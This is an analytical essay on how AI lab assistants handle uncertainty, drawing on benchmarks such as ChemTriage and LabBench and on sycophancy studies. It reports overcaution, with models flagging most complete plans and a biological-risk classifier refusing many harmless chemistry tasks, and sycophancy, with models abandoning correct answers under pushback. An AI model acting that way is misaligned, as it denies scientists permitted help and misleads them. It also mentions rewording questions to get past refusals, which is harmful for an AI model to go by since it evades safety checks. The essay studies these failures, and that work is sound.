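Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ChemTriage*, tested whether models withhold approval from the right plans. They took 34 published syntheses and wrote three versions of a laboratory's records for each. In one example, the plan calls for a fixed volume of a reagent solution. The reviewer should approve the plan if the bottle's certificate gives the expected concentration, ask a person if the certificate omits it, and reject the plan if the solution is so weak that the fixed volume would deliver only 42% of the reagent.

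The researchers compared the older GPT-5.6 Sol working alone, a committee of specialised agents, and their own system, ChemTriage. The table shows how often each made the right decision.

| Reviewer | Approved a supported plan | Asked about a missing fact | Rejected a conflicting plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 15.6% | 84.8% | 78.8% |
| Committee | 51.7% | 14.3% | 75.9% |
| ChemTriage | 38.2% | 84.8% | 90.9% |

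Sol passed 84.8% of the plans that lacked a fact to a person (middle column), but it also passed on 81.2% of the fully supported plans. If half of a laboratory's plans were complete and half lacked a fact, a request for help from Sol would raise the chance that a plan lacked a fact from 50% to about 51%, which is hardly more useful than flagging every plan.

ChemTriage lists the plan's requirements and links each one to the records. It rejects the plan if the records contradict any requirement that matters before the run, refers the plan to a person if any such requirement is unresolved, and approves it otherwise. No later step can overrule a model's finding that the records fail an explicit requirement. The committee lacked this protection. In one case, its lead model recommended rejection, but the program that combined the agents' findings discarded the objections and approved the plan.

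ChemTriage was the only one of the three that clearly distinguished complete plans from incomplete ones. It still asked for help on 62% of the complete plans, and in the example above it approved the plan with the missing concentration. By the same calculation, a request for help from ChemTriage would raise the estimated probability of a missing fact from 50% to about 58%.

The models could read individual numbers: when Zhang and colleagues asked about one quantity at a time, Sol was right 93.8% of the time and a smaller model 98.4%. They struggled when they had to judge, before the run, which of many details mattered. Some of the extra caution may have been sensible, since a review sometimes raised a real question that the answer key did not cover, such as whether anyone had checked how full a sealed vessel could safely be.

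Blank entries in the records were another problem. In a follow-up with the same kind of list, Sol approved 5 of 24 plans that lacked a necessary value. When the value was explicitly marked as missing, it approved 2. The numbers are small, but writing "not recorded" instead of leaving a space takes little effort.

### What refusing would have cost

Extrapolation can be very valuable when errors do little harm. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a molecular cloning project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company. In cloning, biologists join a gene to a small ring of DNA and get bacteria to take it up and copy it. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard protocol, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to suggest more. The final protocol produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

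Two changes were responsible. GPT-5 added a pair of proteins to the step that joins the DNA, which gave a 2.6-fold improvement. It also proposed concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA, which gave a 36-fold improvement. Multiplying these would give about a 94-fold improvement, so the gains combined almost fully.

An assistant that stayed within documented practice would probably not have suggested concentrating the cells or combining the two proteins. Biologists generally avoid the handling needed to concentrate these cells because they consider the cells fragile, although someone had reported a similar idea at an earlier stage of cell preparation. The two proteins were well known separately, but OpenAI found no earlier method that used them together in this way. Each protein alone made the reaction worse than the standard protocol, so a cautious check of one ingredient at a time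 would have ruled both out.

GPT-5 could propose ideas without knowing which would work because the scientists tested them. They tried 44 versions of the joining step and 13 of the bacterial step, mostly measuring each once. When they retested the eight best joining reactions, many of the improvements shrank. If the model had been allowed to propose only changes with an 80% chance of success, it might have proposed none of the changes that worked. Taking such chances was reasonable here because the DNA was harmless, each round took a day or two, and every result could be compared with a baseline. The result is therefore strong evidence against refusing to extrapolate in similar settings, but it doesn't show whether an assistant should refuse when the first failure could hurt someone.

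### Rules that no training data contains

Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tested models in five simulated worlds where documented science was wrong. They built the worlds at ARIA, a British research funding agency, and gave each about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. Their system, Albert, uses a language model to propose hypotheses, choose experiments, run them on simulated instruments and revise its theory for up to 24 hours.

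With GPT-5.5, Albert used experiments to find all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one in a world about cause and effect. In ecology, physics and genetics, it found no more than three of the five. Refusing to extrapolate would have produced nothing in any of these worlds, and answering from memory would have been worse because the familiar rules did not apply.

These scores are generous, however. They come from the best of three runs in each world. A model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule in a given run would have a perfect best score about 70% of the time, but a scientist who ran it once would usually miss at least one rule. Rowstron and Chadha also took no points off for false rules, and they acknowledge that this gives no credit to a model that "carefully refuses to overclaim". If Albert submitted five genetics rules and only three were right, it would score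 the same as if it had submitted only those three, but the scientist would have to work out which two were false.

The test therefore shows that a model can learn beyond its training data when it can experiment freely, but not that it can tell when it has started guessing. Penalizing false rules would test both.

### Refusals that had nothing to do with knowledge

*Science Prediction Universe* tests how well agents rank real experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69. Tu and colleagues attribute all 125 refusals to the provider's safety classifier for biological risk. Both models refused every medicine task and most of the biology and chemistry tasks, but few of the materials science tasks. Opus 5.5 completed three of the 16 unpublished tasks and Fable 5.1 completed two.

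How well these models score depends on how the grader treats refusals. Opus 5.5 led on the public tasks it completed, but it and Fable 5.1 came last when the grader gave the worst possible score to every run without a valid ranking. A materials scientist might reasonably choose Opus 5.5, but it would have been useless to a medical researcher.

The tasks that Opus 5.5 refused were not noticeably harder to predict than those it completed. The other eleven configurations scored only 0.023 lower on the refused tasks, well within the margin of error. A scientist would have been wrong to take these refusals as a sign that the experiments were unpredictable.

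The tasks' content can't fully explain the refusals either, because the same classifier stopped Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on only one public task each. The developer may have applied it more strictly to some models than to others. Tu and colleagues did not assess how dangerous each task was, so we can't tell from their counts how many refusals were mistakes. But a biological-risk filter that stops most chemistry tasks is probably blocking much harmless work.

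### Saying which kind of refusal it is

The right next step depends on why the assistant held back.

| Reason | What the scientist can do |
|---|---|
| There is no evidence for this case | Run a small, safe test or find someone with experience |
| A necessary fact is missing | Look it up or measure it |
| The plan conflicts with the records | Change the plan |
| The request triggered a safety rule | Ask the person responsible for safety, or the provider |

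The most dangerous mistake is to think the assistant refused because it didn't know the answer, when it refused because the experiment looked hazardous. A scientist who makes this mistake might run the experiment to find out. The opposite mistake is less dangerous but probably more common. A chemist who takes ignorance for a safety refusal may drop a harmless reaction, or reword the question until the assistant produces a recipe. Rewording adds no evidence, so the recipe is a guess, and the chemist may trust it more because it took effort to get.

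Distinguishing a missing fact from a conflict also saves time. If a bottle's certificate doesn't give the concentration, the chemist may only need to measure it. If the certificate shows that the solution is too weak, more information won't help, and the chemist has to change the volume or find another bottle.

Explaining a safety refusal in detail could help someone get around the rule, but naming only the category of concern avoids most of this risk. In *Science Prediction Universe*, the refused runs were labeled only as a biological concern, which was enough for the researchers to separate them from failed predictions.

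When a separate classifier stops a run, the language model may have had no part in the decision, so any reason it gave afterwards would be a guess. The software around the model should therefore show the classifier's label directly to the scientist.

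## When should an assistant defer to bench expertise?

Asking someone who has done the work helps only if that person knows something the assistant doesn't. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave the best-known account of what that might be. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi had explained why in a 1962 article. People rely on many small cues while attending to the whole that those cues form, and a cue loses its meaning when they focus on it alone. A chemist who notices that a solution is about to precipitate is watching the solution as a whole, and may not be able to say afterwards which cues led to that judgment.

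### Lasers that nobody built from a paper

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how this kind of knowledge spreads. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The parts were fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

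There were plenty of papers about the laser, and several of the scientists Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. Those who got one working had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. In two cases, scientists tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. In a later conversation published by Fetz and Collins, Collins called it "a very clean result" that everyone with a working laser had spent time with people who had one.

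A language model is in much the same position as those go-betweens, since it has read the details but built nothing. Two failures are only anecdotes, though, and some of what the papers left out could have been written down. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always included enough to show that you had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

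Other details were missing because nobody had realised they mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a circuit diagram that shows a wire joining the capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the resulting long wire would stop the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Now that Collins has described the problem in print, an assistant can warn about it too.

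Some know-how is hard to put in print. Collins and Evans use the term somatic tacit knowledge for the bodily skill needed to build or handle equipment (*Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*). Collins also writes about collective tacit knowledge. Taber (2013), reviewing one of his books, describes it as located in a society rather than in any one person's head. An assistant can't acquire bodily skill by reading, and it can learn collective knowledge only to the extent that the group writes it down.

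The laser builders also held some mistaken beliefs. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this advice found the machining impossible, and Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Yet lasers worked when another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates and when an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. A visitor learning to build the laser from the experts could easily have picked up their mistaken belief about why it worked.

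Collins admitted that the case suited the argument unusually well, because the field was new and little of its craft had become part of routine training. Chemists have written far more about palladium couplings, so an assistant probably misses less there.

### Discussing a field and contributing to it

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish two levels of expertise. Interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting technical conversation with specialists, and contributory expertise is enough to add to their work. Collins has interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports that he has twice passed as a physicist in tests of conversation, after 45 years among people who do the experiments.

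Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that a language model lacks even interactional expertise at the frontier of research, because specialists form their early judgements in conversations that no training data contains. They describe a paper by a physics professor that criticised the standard gravitational-wave detectors. The paper looked professional, but gravitational-wave physicists decided not to study it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. A model that has only the paper's text has less information for judging whether it deserves attention.

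The evidence that models fail in this way is mixed. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up a supposed detection of a merger between a 1,000-solar-mass black hole and a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that the detector could not have identified such a system. But the prompt asked for a write-up rather than a check, and the neutron star limit is in textbooks, so a lack of unwritten knowledge can't explain why most models didn't mention it.

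The same researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, about the fine-structure constant, a number in atomic physics that attracts many fringe theories. Two physicists scored its answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. The scores fell almost to zero only after the researchers loaded ten fringe papers and told the model to treat them as authoritative. Without those papers and that instruction, the model mostly kept to the mainstream view, even though it had never talked to a physicist.

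Models can also contribute to a field now. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. But Chandra and colleagues say agents lack physicists' taste in problems, an impression they could not quantify.

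An assistant may be able to contribute a calculation in a field where it can't tell which questions are worth asking, and a chemist may need more help from it with one part of a request than with another. For the imidazopyridine coupling, the assistant can work out the quantities of each reagent by itself, but it should defer to whoever saw the brown residue in last week's flask about whether the residue was dead catalyst.

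### Knowledge that agents had but did not use

Agents still need people for some tasks, including choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests agents on 20 decisions taken from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw what the laboratory knew at the time and had to commit to a next step. An answer's score is the share it met of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, which are based on what the laboratory decided.

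GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5%, well ahead of the other three agents. The agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the thirteen criteria about which experiment should come first.

Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. Each sentence pointed to evidence that GPT-6 Astra already had, without stating the answer, and GPT-6 Astra got all five right. In one task, a compound set off a strong early signal in dying cells, but the records didn't show whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents had designed the experiment that would settle this but ranked it second. The added sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", and with it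 GPT-6 Astra met 15 of the 20 criteria, up from 4.

Luck is unlikely to explain why GPT-6 Astra got all five decisions right with hints, even though the researchers ran each hinted task only once. If it had a 30% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without help, it would get all five right about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). A more serious problem is that the people who wrote the hints knew the answers. A colleague who doesn't know the answer might point to the wrong evidence. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra could use the right hint, but it doesn't show how often a busy chemist would give one.

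The scores also call for some caution. The test has only twenty tasks, and the company behind it, Gamow Labs, sells tasks like these and reworked any that a model passed too easily. An agent also loses points for a sensible choice that differs from the laboratory's, even if the laboratory chose badly. *LifeSciBench*, a set of about 750 biology tasks from OpenAI, gives some evidence that such tasks are hard for models. The best model passed 36.1% of them, but OpenAI scores its tasks differently, so this figure is not comparable with the Gamow Labs scores.

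If the finding about hints holds up, asking an expert for a hint can take much less time than handing over the whole decision. In the worked example in hours, consulting the expert takes 2 hours and following a wrong protocol wastes 40. Suppose the assistant asks only, "What would you look at first?", and that this takes five minutes and raises its chance of being right from 50% to 80%. The expected loss from answering directly falls from 20 hours to 8, and with a pilot it would now be only 5.4 hours, less than the 6 for a full consultation. A laboratory could get part of this benefit without asking anyone by putting rules as general as the one about causes and bystanders into every prompt.

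### Novices with the wrong plan

When a beginner with an AI assistant fails at the bench, missing hands-on skill may not be the reason. In 2025, Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Some could use language models and the others only the internet. The two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly, and some readers concluded that tacit knowledge was the barrier.

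*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans from November 2026, suggests that conclusion is too simple. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who reached this step as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a workable plan in their last attempt.

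The other 31 participants could not have succeeded, however good their bench skills were. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A wrong plan in a notebook doesn't prove that a model suggested it, since some participants may have misread good advice or asked a confusing question. We also can't tell how many of the 31 would have failed later anyway. But the trial evidently measured the quality of the advice as well as the participants' skill.

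An assistant should check what it can of a failed procedure before it refers the scientist to an expert. Otherwise, an experienced colleague may spend an hour finding a mistake that a calculation or database search would have caught in a minute. Blaming the failure on a lack of practice can also excuse a bad protocol.

### When the expert's answer is the wrong one

Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had made errors on several more of their 50 physics problems. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the solutions, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own work. After these were corrected, the model's answer was right in every case. An assistant trained to defer to the expert would have replaced several correct answers with wrong ones.

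Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found that errors are common in published tests. Physicists examined 152 supposedly wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of problems from public sources, and blamed the model for only four. On two of the sets, most of the rest were correct answers that the grading software had failed to recognise, so they are little evidence of how reliable experts are. The more relevant evidence comes from a set of 50 problems written by specialists in condensed matter. Other specialists had to repair 29 of them and discard one.

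In both studies, experts were needed to establish that the experts' answers were wrong. The model's disagreement was useful because it showed them where to look, but they looked mainly there, so they would probably have missed an error that the model shared. GPT-6 Astra was also sometimes wrong to object. Without web access, it rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

How much weight to give a disagreement depends on how often each side is right. Let p be the assistant's chance of being right and q the expert's, as in the rule for deferring. If their errors are independent and two wrong answers never match, they disagree whenever at least one of them is wrong, so:

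P(assistant right | they disagree) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The chances in this table are illustrative, though 98% is GPT-6 Astra's score on the physics problems and 20% is the experts' score on the unpublished experiments in *SciPredict*.

| Question | p | q | Assistant right | Expert right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-defined calculation | 0.98 | 0.90 | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| A routine, well-documented reaction | 0.90 | 0.90 | 47% | 47% | 5% |
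| A new reaction close to the expert's own work | 0.50 | 0.90 | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| An experiment without precedent for either | 0.20 | 0.20 | 17% | 17% | 67% |

If a bench expert is right 90% of the time, an assistant should usually defer to them about a new reaction, but rarely about a calculation. When an experiment has no precedent, the expert and the assistant are most likely both wrong, so arguing is rarely useful and the assistant should suggest a test instead.

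### Agreement given to please

Sycophancy is agreement given to please. It can look exactly like deference, since in both cases the assistant says "You're right" and changes the recipe. But a sycophantic assistant gives way to anyone who seems unhappy with the answer, while a deferring one changes its answer because the chemist is likely to know better. A deferring assistant should therefore give way less readily to someone who is guessing.

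Experiments suggest that many models change their answers when merely questioned. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The question contains no information about the subject, so a model with good reasons for its answer had no reason to change it.

Models also give up correct answers about science. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) tested four open models on a set of multiple-choice science questions, using misleading conversations over several turns.

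| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3% | 62.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 1.7% |

The largest model abandoned far more correct answers than two smaller ones, even though it was about as accurate at the start. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length before answering, hardly changed its answers. A laboratory can't tell from a model's size or test scores whether the model will keep a correct answer.

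A model sometimes changes its answer under pushback because it was only guessing. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reduces this problem by counting only questions that a model still got right when the answer options were reordered. Pushback without any content then changed 0.8% of the answers from one small model, 10.7% from another and 38.6% from a third. The first figure comes from very few cases, but the third shows that a model can abandon something it reliably knows because a user objected.

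In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. For any given model, the rate varied by no more than 4.4 points between users who called themselves beginners and users who called themselves advanced, so the models were not deferring to expertise. An assistant can reasonably ignore a claim of expertise that anybody can type, but it shouldn't agree with everybody instead.

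Bad arguments misled models more than bare opinions did. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to probability problems in three ways. The models' performance fell by 34% on average when the suggestion included a misleading justification, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the original problems but also among the most easily misled.

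Most of these models are small or have since been replaced, so the rates may not apply to the assistants that scientists use now. The tests also favor models that never defer. Such a model gets a perfect score when the user is always wrong, but it would be a poor laboratory assistant. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore counts both regressive flips, from a right answer to a wrong one, and progressive flips, from a wrong answer to a right one.

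Suppose an assistant suggests 100 recipes, 60 of which are right, and a chemist objects to all of them. An assistant that always defers loses the 60 good recipes, and one that never defers keeps the 40 bad ones. Neither learns anything from the chemist. A laboratory could test an assistant by having its chemists object to a mixture of good and bad recipes, then counting how many of each the assistant abandons.

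### Observation, mechanism or insistence

Before changing its answer, an assistant could check whether the expert has added an observation, suggested a mechanism or only insisted.

An observation is a report of something the expert saw happen, such as "I ran this in March and the starting material vanished, but there was no product." It should usually carry the most weight with the assistant, because the assistant could not have learned it by reading. The assistant still has to separate what the expert saw from what the expert concluded. The laser builders had seen precisely machined electrodes work, but that did not show that rough ones would fail.

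A mechanism is a reason why something should or shouldn't work, and the assistant can check it without trusting the person who offers it. Critics of the A-Lab, for example, could point to a peak that should have appeared in an X-ray scan and didn't. But the dice experiment shows how easily a plausible explanation can mislead a model, so before accepting a mechanism, the assistant should work out what else it predicts and compare that with known results.

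Insisting on a claim adds no new information, but tacit knowledge often sounds like insistence. A chemist with 20 years at the bench may say "that won't work" and be right without being able to explain why. An assistant that ignored every unexplained objection would miss much of the value of bench expertise.

The way out is to look at how often the person's objections have been right. Suppose the assistant gives a recipe a 70% chance of working. The chemist objects, and the laboratory's records show that this chemist objects to 80% of the recipes that later fail and to 20% of those that work. The recipe's chance of working is now:

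(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

With the costs in the worked example, that changes the best choice from running a pilot to asking the expert for a different protocol. If the chemist objected to half of the good recipes and half of the bad ones, the chance would stay at 70%. Without any record, the assistant can't do this calculation, but it can try to turn the hunch into an observation by asking, "What happened the last time you tried something like this?"

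An assistant should pay particular attention to an expert's hunch about whether a result is predictable, because the experts' ratings of predictability in *SciPredict* showed which of the models' predictions to trust. A chemist who says nobody can predict the result may be giving better advice than one who picks a ligand.

### An argument about position 6

In an invented conversation, a chemist wants to couple benzamide with an imidazopyridine that has bromine at position 6. The assistant has found the results for position 8 but not those for position 6. It suggests XantPhos and sodium tert-butoxide, which gave an 80% yield at position 8, and estimates a 40% chance of a useful yield at position 6.

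The chemist replies that the reaction won't work but gives no reason. The assistant has no record of this chemist's earlier objections, so it says its estimate is still 40% and asks whether the chemist has seen the reaction fail or has a reason to expect it to.

The chemist's reason is that a nitrogen atom in the ring will bind to the palladium and stop the reaction. The assistant checks its results and finds that the compound with the bromine at position 8 contains the same nitrogen and still gave 80%. Binding alone can't be the explanation, although it might matter more when the bromine is somewhere else. The assistant lowers its estimate slightly, to 35%, and suggests adding some of the ring without any bromine to a coupling that normally works. If the yield collapses, the ring is interfering with the catalyst.

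Then the chemist remembers that a colleague tried the reaction last spring. The starting material was gone by morning, but nobody could isolate a product. The assistant asks whether the colleague used the same ligand and base and checked directly for the product, and the chemist says yes to both. This result is stronger evidence than everything else in the conversation. The assistant lowers its estimate that the recipe will work to about 5%, withdraws the recipe and proposes screening a plate of different ligands and bases.

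The chemist was right from the beginning, but the assistant was also right not to defer immediately. If it had apologised and named another ligand after the first objection, the chemist might never have mentioned the failed reaction, and the new suggestion would have been no better informed than the first.

If the chemist had offered nothing beyond the first objection and asked for a different ligand, the assistant should have written the protocol with that ligand, because the compound and the decision belong to the chemist. It should not have said that it now agreed. It could have kept its own estimate in the notes and suggested one extra well with XantPhos to settle the disagreement by experiment.

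## How should an assistant tell a scientist what it does not know?

In that invented argument, the chemist could challenge the assistant because it had shown its evidence, given a probability and suggested a test. A warning that omits these leaves a scientist with nothing to check. A useful warning about an undocumented case has five parts:

- the nearest documented case
- how the present case differs from it
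- which step of the procedure the doubt concerns
- how likely the procedure is to fail
- what observation would settle the question

If the assistant describes the closest case it knows and how the chemist's reaction differs, the chemist can correct it by pointing to a closer case or explaining why the difference doesn't matter. Naming the uncertain step also shows the chemist which advice is not in doubt. If only the coupling is uncertain, the chemist can still use the advice on drying the solvent and purifying the product.

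The last two parts help the chemist decide what to do. *U-Lens* (2026) reports a study in which people read long answers from a language model, highlighted anything that seemed uncertain and explained how they might respond. It describes three stages in handling a doubt: interpreting it, evaluating it and deciding what to do about it. A statement such as "There is little literature on this" helps only with interpreting.

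### Three replies to the same request

Before Sotnik and colleagues published their results, a chemist might have asked an assistant how to couple benzamide with the bromine at position 6 of the imidazopyridine. If the assistant had answered "Use XantPhos and sodium tert-butoxide in toluene at 100 °C" without saying it was unsure, the chemist would have had no reason to try the reaction on a small scale first. This ligand and base gave almost no product at position 6, so the chemist would have lost whatever material went into the flask.

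An assistant that uses a blanket disclaimer gives the same recipe and adds, "AI can make mistakes, so please consult a qualified chemist." The warning is true, but it applies equally to a coupling with a thousand precedents, and the reader is already a qualified chemist.

A specific warning might read:

> XantPhos and sodium tert-butoxide in toluene at 100 °C are a common starting point for joining amides to aromatic bromides. I found no published coupling at a bromine on this ring. The closest case is a patent in which an iodine atom on the ring reacted and the bromine did not. Iodine usually reacts first, so the bromine may still work, but I can't tell whether the palladium will attach there or whether the ring will survive the conditions. I'd guess the chance of a useful yield is roughly one in three. I suggest running one small reaction overnight before committing more than a few milligrams,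 and checking for the product as well as leftover starting material.

This reply recommends the same recipe, and the recipe still fails, but the chemist loses only a few milligrams and a night, and learns from the result. If the starting material is still there in the morning, the palladium is probably not reacting with the bromine, and a different ligand might help. If the starting material is gone and there is no product, something else is consuming it, and more heat would probably make that worse.

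The assistant should have given the same warning for morpholine, which turned out to couple well at this position. The warning would have been correct in both cases, because it describes a lack of evidence and doesn't predict failure. For morpholine, following it would have meant running one small reaction, which would have worked.

The weakest part of the reply is the one-in-three estimate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models on a range of tasks, found that the models' confidence was higher than their accuracy on average. The model's own estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. A count from the laboratory's records would be better, such as "4 of your last 12 couplings on new rings worked". That count is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 10% to 65%, but the chemist can see where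 the number came from and how few reactions it is based on.

### How people respond to expressed doubt

A good estimate is useful only if it changes what the reader believes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures two ways this can go wrong. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. If the model's confidence averages 60% and its readers' averages 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model's confidence and the readers' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

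In the study, longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. An assistant should therefore put its doubt next to the recipe and keep the explanation short, since a chemist may give more weight to a page of plausible mechanism than to a one-sentence warning.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps only to the extent that the confidence is accurate. If a model is 90% confident in its claims about an undocumented ring but right only one time in five, matching the wording would convey its overconfidence more accurately.

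Small differences in wording also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions, most of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. This may be because "it's not clear" sounds like a fact about medicine, while "I'm not sure" prompts the reader to check this particular answer. It is useful for a chemist to know whether the whole field lacks an answer or only the assistant does.

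More detailed signals of uncertainty do not always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on where in an answer to show it.

| Where the uncertainty appeared | Effect on users |
|---|---|
| On individual words or word fragments | Agreed with the AI more often, with no sign that they detected errors better |
| On statements relating one thing to another | Clicked fewer links and searched the web less; said they relied more on the AI; were less confident in their own final answers |
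| On the answer as a whole | Were less confident in their own final answers |

The first result suggests a risk in highlighting doubtful words in a recipe, because readers may assume the unhighlighted words are reliable. If an assistant highlights only "XantPhos", the chemist may stop questioning the base, even though the best recipe at position 6 also needed a different base.

The second result is a real objection to the five-part warning, which is also a structured account of where the doubt lies. People who received such an account checked less themselves, apparently because they felt the system had done the checking for them. The assistant could reduce this risk by linking to the patent in its warning and asking for an observation that the chemist can make only by running the small reaction. A chemist who skips a web search because the assistant seems thorough would still have to run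 the reaction to answer.

Researchers testing whether warnings work have to count the good advice people reject as well as the bad advice they accept. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) does this in a user study with 60 multiple-choice questions and 20 people for each version of the display. It measures the share of cases in which people accepted a right answer from the model or rejected a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 7 of 10 answers right. Someone who accepts everything scores 70%, and someone who rejects everything because of the warnings scores 30%. The warnings are worth having only if they raise people's scores above 70%.

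Answering medical questions or multiple-choice tests is very different from working in a chemistry lab. Chemists can check a doubtful recipe by running it, and they have to live with the result if they trust it, so they might respond to an assistant's uncertainty more carefully than study participants do. They might also ignore warnings more readily because of their long experience with safety labels. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility with chemists who were deciding whether to run a reaction.

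### The cost of warning too often

In the earlier example of 50 answers, four of the five errors were among the five answers about undocumented rings. Suppose the chemist has time for five pilots and picks them at random from the answers with a warning.

| Answers with a warning | Chance that a warned answer is wrong | Wrong answers among the five tested, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 10% | 0.5 |
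| The five on undocumented rings and 15 others at random | 22% | 1.1 |
| Only the five on undocumented rings | 80% | 4 |

If every answer carries a warning, the chemist might as well choose the pilots at random. Under the narrowest policy, the one error about a documented ring gets no warning, but the chemist would almost certainly have missed it under the other policies too.

The table also assumes that the chemist keeps reading the warnings. A chemist who runs five pilots because of five warnings, and sees all five recipes work, will reasonably pay less attention to the sixth warning. If the assistant warns about everything, all five recipes work 58% of the time (0.9⁵ is about 0.59, and slightly less without replacement). If it warns only about undocumented rings, four of the five pilots fail and the chemist learns to take the warnings seriously. In *ChemTriage*, GPT-5.6 Sol warned about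 almost everything.

A simple test for including a warning is whether it would change what a sensible reader does. In the worked example measured in hours, running a pilot or asking an expert was the better choice when the chance of success was below 87%, so a doubt that lowers the estimate from 99% to 95% would not change the decision and can be left out of the reply. The threshold is higher when a failure would be worse.

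The assistant can state limitations that apply to every answer, such as its training cutoff, once at the start of a project. Repeating them under each recipe makes it harder for the scientist to find the caveat specific to that recipe.

### How LifeSciBench grades caveats

OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* is one of the few science tests that give marks for caveats. The 173 scientists who wrote its tasks have doctorates and experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Each task has its own rubric, with an average of 25 criteria, and an answer passes if it earns 70% of the points.

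One task asks whether promising results in mice carrying human microglia, the brain's immune cells, are enough evidence to support a possible antibody treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The marking list has 72 points, and a pass takes 51. Concluding that the mouse experiments are not enough earns only 5, so an answer that just said "more research is needed" would fail. The other 67 points are for specific reasons. For instance, an answer gets 9 points for explaining that the mice can't show how much antibody would bind elsewhere in the body and so never reach the brain.

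Another task asks for cancer drugs that might suit a particular patient. An answer earns 6 points on one criterion for suggesting the right drug, but only if it also acknowledges that the drug is not yet standard treatment for that cancer.

OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) compares GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-science model, with GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since replaced.

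| Tasks | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks (share passed) | 36.1% | 25.7% |
| Tasks that require handling of uncertainty and caveats | 44.8% | 29.3% |
| Tasks that require useful or actionable output | 44.7% | 29.1% |

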